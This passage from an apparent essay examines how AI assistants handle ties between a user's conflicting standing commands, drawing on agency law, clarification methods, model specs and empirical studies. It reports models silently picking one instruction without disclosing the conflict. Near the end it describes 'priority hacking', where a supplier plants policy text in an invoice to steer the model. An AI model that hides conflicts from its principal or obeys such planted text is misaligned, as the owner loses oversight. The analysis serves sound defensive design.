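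An assistant that has computed two extensions is in the same position as the Arizona title company. It knows that there is a conflict and can message the owner in seconds, so it would struggle to defend choosing one extension without asking. An assistant that computes only one extension doesn't know about the conflict, but the standard also covers what an agent *should* realise, and a builder can reasonably add a check for a second extension.

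The legal conditions also resemble parts of the calculation. "If time permits" roughly corresponds to q, and modern communications have made it easy to ask. Goff's remark leaves out the stakes, so an agent could read it as a reason to ask about paper shops, though I doubt that any court would find fault with one who didn't.

When an instruction is ambiguous, the principal usually meant one thing, and the agent has to find out which. But when two clear commands conflict, there may be no earlier intention about the conflict to recover, so the assistant should ask the owner what she wants now rather than what she meant.

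Courts have also had to interpret silence. In *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), agents had made contracts that their principals could arguably reject by giving notice. The High Court of Australia held that if the principals failed to object within a reasonable time, a jury could infer that they had agreed. An assistant that writes "if I haven't heard from you by five, I'll hold it" relies on a similar inference. The owner's silence gives it a fair basis for holding at five, but a much weaker basis for recording that the owner prefers holding.

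The law also does not expect an agent to question every instruction. The UK Supreme Court decided against Mrs Philipp because her instruction was clear, and a bank must normally carry out a customer's clear and valid instruction promptly, without judging whether it is wise.

### Methods for language models

The simplest way to get a language model to ask is to tell it to. The prompts in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) include an instruction to seek clarification if the goal is ambiguous or lacks key details. An instruction like this may not cover a tie between the owner's commands, because each command can be clear and complete.

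Prompting has other weaknesses. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted models either asked about every query or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models often recognised an ambiguous question but rarely asked for clarification, and were even less likely to ask when given retrieved documents. For a system with standing commands, this is a reason to run the conflict alarm in ordinary code and have that code trigger the question, so that noticing the conflict and acting on it don't both depend on the model.

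A common alternative is a confidence threshold, under which the agent keeps asking until it is, say, 90 per cent sure. Dong and colleagues compared this with a direct calculation of the value of information. Their agent works as follows:

1. The language model assigns probabilities to the things the user might want.
2. For each candidate question, it predicts the possible answers and how each would change those probabilities.
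3. The agent compares the expected result of its best act after the answer with that of its best act now, and subtracts the cost of the question.
4. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive one.

One test mixed two guessing games with different stakes. The agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1, or diagnose one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. With the same penalty per question in both games, the value-of-information agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after the threshold agent had stopped. Other tests involved choosing flights for a user with unknown preferences and shopping from requests with missing details. Across 20 combinations of task and penalty, the value-of-information method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18.

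Both exceptions occurred with Gemini-2.5-Flash on the guessing games. The value-of-information method's lead over the best alternative grew from 0.34 to 1.36 points as the penalty per question rose from 0.01 to 0.05, but at a penalty of 0.10 it trailed by 0.90. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate estimates, the method should on average do no worse than never asking, since it can always choose not to ask. The model presumably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues also found its probabilities less reliable for diseases than for animals. A builder who adopts the method for an owner whose time is valuable should therefore require a question's estimated benefit to clearly exceed its penalty.

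Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add the possibility that the user corrects the assistant after it acts. Their method, REVOIR, estimates the value of asking first and the value of acting and perhaps being corrected, and asks only if the first is higher. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions, both when the assistant's answer ended the conversation and when a simulated user could correct it. With a small Llama model, REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were possible and needed fewer clarifications overall, counting corrections, while the other methods needed more clarifications overall.

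The second test was a simulated kitchen, where the assistant prepared meals for users with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions, and an assistant that always asked scored about six points lower than REVOIR. Increasing a general-purpose model's reasoning effort didn't produce the same behaviour. Above the "low" setting, models asked very few questions and seemed to use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer.

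Both methods look only one question ahead, so they can miss questions that are useful together. Suppose paying is right only if the owner values prompt payment and also has money coming in this week, each with probability 0.5. The chance that paying is right is 0.25, so the assistant holds, with an expected loss of 5. A "yes" to either question alone raises the chance to 0.5, still below the 5/6 needed to pay, so the assistant would hold whatever the answer. It therefore asks neither question, even though knowing both answers would remove the expected loss of 5. Putting both questions in one message solves the problem here.

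Li and colleagues instead train the model with two kinds of reward. To teach it how to ask, their method, CIGAsk, rewards each question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer under a fixed reference model. To teach it when to ask, a separate reward at the end depends on whether the query was ambiguous. On three benchmarks, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed the strongest competing method, which used a larger model. Neither reward accounts for how much a wrong answer would harm the user.

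Ties between standing commands are in some ways easier to handle than these tests, because the extensions already supply a short list of what the user might mean. The agents of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have to generate those hypotheses themselves. The system should still add "something else" to the list and estimate how likely it is.

To find out whether an agent asks at the right times, a tester needs cases where it should ask and cases where it shouldn't. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs scenarios in which details are missing or ambiguous with versions in which the agent should simply act, and runs both in an environment where the agent can carry out the action. The invoice case is easy to test the same way, with one version in which the owner leaves the two payment commands unranked and another in which she ranks the budget limit first. An agent that asks in both versions wastes her time,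 and one that holds the invoice in both without telling her has probably not noticed the tie.

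## What do current language models do with conflicting instructions?

A language model can act on standing commands without using default logic. It reads them as text, and when they conflict, its training determines whether it holds back, picks an extension or asks for clarification. The companies that build the best-known models publish rules for these conflicts, and researchers have measured how models behave in them.

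### What OpenAI prescribes

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, settles most conflicts with a ranking called the chain of command. The highest level, root, contains rules that nobody can override. The lower levels are, in order, system (OpenAI's other rules), developer (the companies or people who build on the model), user (the person using it) and guidelines, which context alone is enough to override. Text that a tool returns, such as a web page, has no authority of its own.

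The owner of the small firm writes all her commands herself, so they usually have the same level. OpenAI breaks such ties by time. An instruction in a later message supersedes an earlier one at the same level that it contradicts, and the model should typically ignore the earlier one. This is the choice policy with recency as the added ranking.

The rule compares messages, so it doesn't settle a conflict between two commands in the same message. It also removes a command entirely, whereas default logic blocks it only in situations where the conflict occurs. Suppose the owner writes in March to pay invoices on arrival and in June to pay nothing once the budget has run out. A model that treated the March command as superseded would stop paying invoices on arrival even when there was money left.

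*Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A user asks for a summary of the morning's emails without any sender names, and then asks who sent the one about the project deadline. Most people would take the second request as an exception for one email. If it cancelled the privacy instruction, the next summary would include names. OpenAI tells models to consider the intent behind instructions as well as their wording. This should prevent the worst readings, but the model still has to judge how much of the earlier instruction applies.

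The chain of command can also rank the owner's commands in ways she didn't intend. If she is both developer and user, a command in her developer instructions outranks one she later types into the chat. In very long ChatGPT conversations, the software cuts part of the history and favours the newest and most relevant parts. If an old standing command is cut, the model can't report that a newer command conflicts with it.

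When two root-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. In practice, this rule is a choice policy with caution as its tie-breaker, although it resembles the skeptical policy. Most root-level rules are prohibitions, and a model can obey any number of prohibitions by doing nothing. A real conflict therefore needs at least one principle that requires action, and inaction breaks that principle. If both principles required action, as the commands about Ann and Bo do, inaction would break both.

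OpenAI also wants models to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" when an action depends on assumptions about the user's intent. Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files.

| Situation | What the model should do | Closest policy |
|---|---|---|
| A later message contradicts an earlier one at the same level | Follow the later one | Choice, by recency |
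| Two root-level principles conflict | Do nothing | Choice, by caution |
| An act depends on a guess about the user's intent | Ask, as appropriate | Asking |
| The model is unable to carry out one instruction | Be open about it and follow the rest | Skeptical, with disclosure |

The last row's duty to be open applies to instructions beyond the model's abilities. The general rule for a superseded instruction is only to ignore it. So a model that silently follows the later of two messages may be doing what OpenAI prescribes, even if the owner would have liked to know about the conflict.

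### The 2026 rules

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a text organised around five values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the part on faithfulness to human intent contains an updated chain of command. The blogger Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, so the rule about later messages has presumably survived.

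The guidance on intent is more detailed. According to Mowshowitz, a model faced with an ambiguous request should cover all the possibilities if it can, and otherwise ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative. A model can easily cover the possibilities with text, for example by drafting two versions of a letter, but it can't do so when it has only one signed report to send to either Ann or Bo.

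Mowshowitz also quotes a passage under which a model's prediction of a user's choice doesn't count as the user's own choice. In a tie, the assistant may therefore estimate that the owner probably wants the invoice paid and use that estimate, but it shouldn't record the payment as her decision.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies less on fixed rules. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses "principals" to mean Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. Anthropic describes its advice on weighing helpfulness against other values as heuristics. It also issues more specific guidelines, which Claude should put ahead of general helpfulness but should never conflict with the constitution as a whole. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

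Heuristics of this kind don't commit a model to any one of the three policies, so it can treat a tie over stationery differently from a tie over a lawsuit, which a fixed rule about recency doesn't allow. But the owner can't tell from the document what the model will do with her invoice.

Written rules describe how a model is meant to behave, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models didn't yet fully reflect its Model Spec. OpenAI's public test set for compliance covers 225 focus areas with 596 prompts. This averages fewer than three prompts per area, too few to show how reliably a model handles one particular kind of tie between instructions.

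### Noticing a conflict and mentioning it

Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, tested how five small and mid-sized models handle conflicting instructions of equal authority. Each prompt assigned two opposing personas, such as buyer and seller or risk-seeking and risk-averse, and gave no rule for conflicts. There were eight pairs of personas with 20 tasks each, half designed to favour one persona and half the other. The models did each task three times for every combination of three wordings of the double assignment and two orders. This produced about 14,400 answers in total, which another language model labelled.

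When asked directly whether it was possible to satisfy both personas, the models acknowledged a conflict in 72 per cent of replies. While doing the tasks, they stated the conflict in only 22 per cent of answers, mentioned some tension without calling the personas incompatible in another 36 per cent, and mentioned nothing in 42 per cent. The gap appeared in every model but varied in size. Llama 3.1 8B recognised the conflict in nearly every direct check but rarely mentioned it in its answers, while Gemini Flash-Lite was the most likely to mention it unprompted.

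In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with more ordinary requests. They wrote 100 detailed instructions for tasks such as emails, stories and travel plans, then added demands that contradicted existing ones. For example, one email must have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. They first asked 18 models whether an instruction contained a conflict. The scores below for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are F1 scores, which combine the share of real conflicts a model finds with the share of its reported conflicts that are real. Random guessing scores about 49.

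| Models | Asked about the conflict | Given the task |
|---|---|---|
| Five models (Lee and colleagues) | acknowledge it in 72% of replies | state it in 22% |
| GPT-4o (He and colleagues) | F1 of 84.9 | answers without a warning in 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (He and colleagues) | F1 of 87.3 | alerts the user in 45% |

The GPT-4o figure is for instructions with one or two conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of the models at alerting users to conflicts. It was released in September 2025, and most of the other models in both studies are small or older, so the latest models may disclose conflicts more often.

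The table doesn't establish that models notice conflicts and leave them out of their answers, because a direct question also prompts a model to look for a conflict. In an ordinary task, a model may not look for one, or it may find one and not mention it. The 36 per cent of answers that hint at a tension suggest that models fairly often find a conflict without reporting it, at least with personas. A model that doesn't look needs a separate check before it starts the task, and one that looks but doesn't report the conflict needs an instruction to do so.

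Alerting the user to a conflict more often isn't always better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification in 36 per cent of cases. In 9 per cent, it resolved the conflict itself and told the user, which was its least common response. He et al. prefer a question before any draft, but a user can correct a wrong email draft in seconds, so a draft with a one-line note about the conflict would often serve her better.

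The Claude models and GPT-4o mentioned conflicts less often when an instruction contained fewer of them. This is a problem for someone with twenty standing commands, who will usually face one conflict at a time. Conflicts between different kinds of demand were also harder to detect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7 when both demands were of the same kind, such as two limits on length, and 74.6 when they were of different kinds, such as a required phrase and a required style.

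The owner's payment commands are probably even harder. An email can never have both exactly five sentences and at least ten, so a model can detect that conflict from the two commands alone. "Pay on arrival" and "pay nothing once the budget has run out" conflict only once the budget has run out, so a model has to consider both commands together with the bank balance to detect the conflict.

### How models settle it

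Lee and colleagues also labelled how each answer dealt with the two personas:

- 45 per cent followed one persona and dropped the other.
- 30 per cent were compromises.
- 23 per cent kept the personas separate within the answer.
- 2 per cent were refusals.

Almost no answers left the conflict unresolved. The largest group matched the choice policy, while refusals, the closest equivalent to holding back, were rare. The other two kinds of answer, compromising and addressing each side separately, are possible when the instructions concern personas. An adviser can be moderately cautious, and an answer can contain one paragraph for the buyer and another for the seller, but an assistant must either send a signed report or not send it.

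Compromises were often less balanced than they looked. The judging model rated every answer on a five-point scale from one persona to the other, and 35 per cent of the compromises were off the midpoint. In the buyer and seller pair, 62 per cent of compromises leaned towards the buyer and only 30 per cent were in the middle.

Across all the pairs, the one-sided answers divided almost equally, 52 per cent to 48. But in the buyer and seller pair, 48 per cent of all answers sided with the buyer and 14 per cent with the seller. Averaging over unrelated conflicts hid this bias. An owner checking her assistant's log for favouritism should therefore group the ties by subject before counting them.

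The wording of the prompt changed the form of the answers. Telling the model to act "as A" and "as B" made it more likely to treat the two personas separately, while blending the traits without naming the personas made one-sided answers more common. The total variation distance between the three ways of wording the assignment averaged 0.283, compared with 0.032 between simple paraphrases. This distance is the share of answers that would have to change category to make two sets of results match. The lean towards one persona changed much less than the form did, so a builder who rewrites the prompt until the answers look balanced may have changed their form without much changing which persona they favour.

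### The same two lines in a different place

A model can favour one persona over another because of its content. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) removed that influence in *Position, Role or Label* by using interchangeable demands and moving them around. They built 1,080 scenarios in which up to five instructions conflict over a detail such as which file to write to or how to capitalise the field names in a piece of data. The instructions come from an operator's policy, a configuration file, the user, a tool's output and a saved memory note. The researchers tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the largest with 122 billion. The Qwen models ran both with and without a reasoning stage before the answer, which makes 26 configurations in all. Ordinary code, rather than a judging model, scored all 1,887,356 replies.

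One experiment, similar to the case of an owner whose commands conflict, set a user's instruction against a note the user had saved in an earlier session. Among the replies that followed either one, 72 to 95 per cent followed whichever came first when both were in one message. When each had its own message, 23 to 63 per cent followed the first, and the later one was followed more often in 16 of the 26 configurations.

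Qwen3-8B without reasoning followed the first of two conflicting instructions 87 per cent of the time when both were in one message, and 34 per cent of the time when they were in separate messages. Suppose the owner has saved "keep records in folder A" as one note and "keep records in folder B" as a later one. A model that behaved this way would mostly use B. If she pasted the two notes into a single message in the same order, it would mostly use A, even though what she wanted had not changed.

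Larger models showed the effect too. Without reasoning, the smallest Qwen 3.5 model followed the first line in one message 85 per cent of the time, and the 27-billion-parameter version did so 89 per cent of the time.

With personas, by contrast, Lee and colleagues found that order had only a small effect. The studies used different models, but the content may explain much of the difference in results. A model may lean towards buyer or seller strongly enough to outweigh their order, but it has little reason to prefer one way of capitalising a field name, so position decides. If so, position matters most in the ties where the owner is also least likely to mind the outcome, and the main danger is in cases like the folders, where a mixture is worse than either option.

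In a keyword search, at most 2.92 per cent of "decided" replies to two-way conflicts flagged or hedged the conflict. Decided replies are those that followed one of the instructions, so the figure excludes replies in which a model asked a question without choosing. The search could also have missed warnings phrased in other words. The figure is still good evidence that models rarely mention a conflict when they follow one of the instructions.

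### What training on a ranking changes

In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed that models should rank system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs. Developers have since trained this instruction hierarchy into models, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for following the higher-ranked source. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to prioritize system messages, then developer messages, then user messages.

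The training seems to have some effect. Laddha and colleagues placed an operator's instruction first, in the system or developer message, and a conflicting line later. When gpt-oss acted at all, it followed the operator's instruction in most conflicts, but every Qwen configuration followed it in fewer than half. Qwen3-8B without reasoning followed it in about 7 per cent.

But the official channel did little to help. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the researchers also sent the operator's line as an ordinary user message with a label naming its source. Models followed the labelled version more often than the one sent through the official channel in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The researchers also cite work by Yilin Geng and colleagues, who found that a phrase such as "CEO requires" in a user message influenced models more than the system role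 did. An owner who words one command as "company policy" may therefore give it a priority she never intended.

A model may not follow a ranking even when the owner states one. In another experiment, Laddha and colleagues tagged each instruction with a priority from 1 to 6 and told the model that the lowest number wins. The smallest Qwen models followed this rule only about half the time, while Qwen3.5-27B reached 94 per cent without reasoning. Reasoning raised Qwen3.5-4B from 66 to 88 per cent. Even with only two tiers, no model followed the ranking in as many as 95 per cent of its usable replies.

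Some deployments need many more privilege levels. Laddha and colleagues describe ManyIH, a benchmark in which Zhang and colleagues (2026) tagged instructions with up to twelve levels and tested 13 models on conflicts among two to five instructions. More reasoning effort improved accuracy for some models.

An assistant that pays the invoice may therefore be ignoring a ranking or breaking a tie, and only a test with both ranked and unranked commands can show which. A builder who needs the ranking to hold every time should apply it in ordinary code and give the model only the commands that remain.

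Training on a hierarchy also gives a model little practice with ties, where conflicting instructions have equal rank. A model that learns well to favor one source may become quicker to pick a side even in a tie, when no source should win. Researchers could test this by comparing how often the model mentions a conflict before and after the training.

### Is there a stable ranking underneath?

Tang and colleagues describe a model's choices as a "priority graph". An arrow runs from one instruction to another if the model's output favours the first when the two compete in a given context. The arrows for every pair give a picture of the model's own ranking. They leave open how to measure "favours", and suggest that it could be anything from the probabilities of the outputs to a more complex score.

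On this definition, the graph has an arrow for almost every pair, because a model seldom gives two outputs exactly the same probability. A pair that the owner deliberately left unranked looks just like a pair that she ranked, except perhaps that the model's preference is weaker. Silent picks are therefore unsurprising, since the model can produce an answer without ever representing the conflict as a tie.

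However, the model's graph isn't a ranking in the earlier sense. Tang and colleagues point out that it can contain cycles, in which a model favours A over B, B over C and C over A, and that its arrows can change with the context. A priority between defaults can't contain cycles, and if it changed with the context, the owner's ranking would depend on how a message was phrased.

The experiments on position also cast doubt on a fixed ranking. Luce's choice axiom, a standard assumption in choice theory, says that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. If it held, a builder could test a model on pairs of commands and predict what it would do with five. Laddha and colleagues tried this and found that a ranking of the sources from pairs didn't carry over to larger sets by itself. Their forecasts for three and five conflicting instructions improved in every configuration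 once they included whether each instruction came before or after the task request. So adding or moving an unrelated request may change which of the owner's two commands the model follows.

A model like this doesn't follow a choice policy in a useful sense. It picks one extension each time, but the owner can't predict which one from her commands and the facts, and she can't rely on it to pick the same one next time. Suppose a model had an 87 per cent chance of filing each record in folder A, independently of the others, where 87 per cent is the first line's share in the Qwen3-8B example. The chance that twenty records all end up in one folder would be only about 6 per cent. The true figure could be much higher, because 87 per cent is an average over many scenarios and a model may be consistent within each. Finding out would require repeated runs of the same case.

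People can also exploit unstable priorities by writing a context that makes the model favour the instruction they want, which Tang and colleagues call priority hacking. For example, a supplier could print on its invoice that the customer's new policy puts prompt payment first. Text in a document has no authority under OpenAI's chain of command, but a model that responds to official-sounding labels may follow it anyway.

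Tang and colleagues propose letting the model check such claims against a trustworthy outside source before it acts. This works for facts, since the assistant can look up the bank balance to see whether the budget has run out. It can't settle which command matters more to the owner unless the model asks her. They accept that some dilemmas can't be solved this way, and they leave open whether a model should then refuse, ask for clarification or state its own position.

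Before relying on a model to handle ties, a builder can run the invoice case in eight versions, with the two payment commands in either order, in one message or two, and with or without a stated ranking. Each version needs several runs. If the ranked versions don't all give the answer the ranking requires, the ranking belongs in code. If the unranked versions give different answers depending on the order of the commands or whether they share a message, the builder should choose a tie-breaker and apply it outside the model. The builder can also read the replies to the unranked versions to see whether the model tells the owner about the conflict, which a log of payments would not show.
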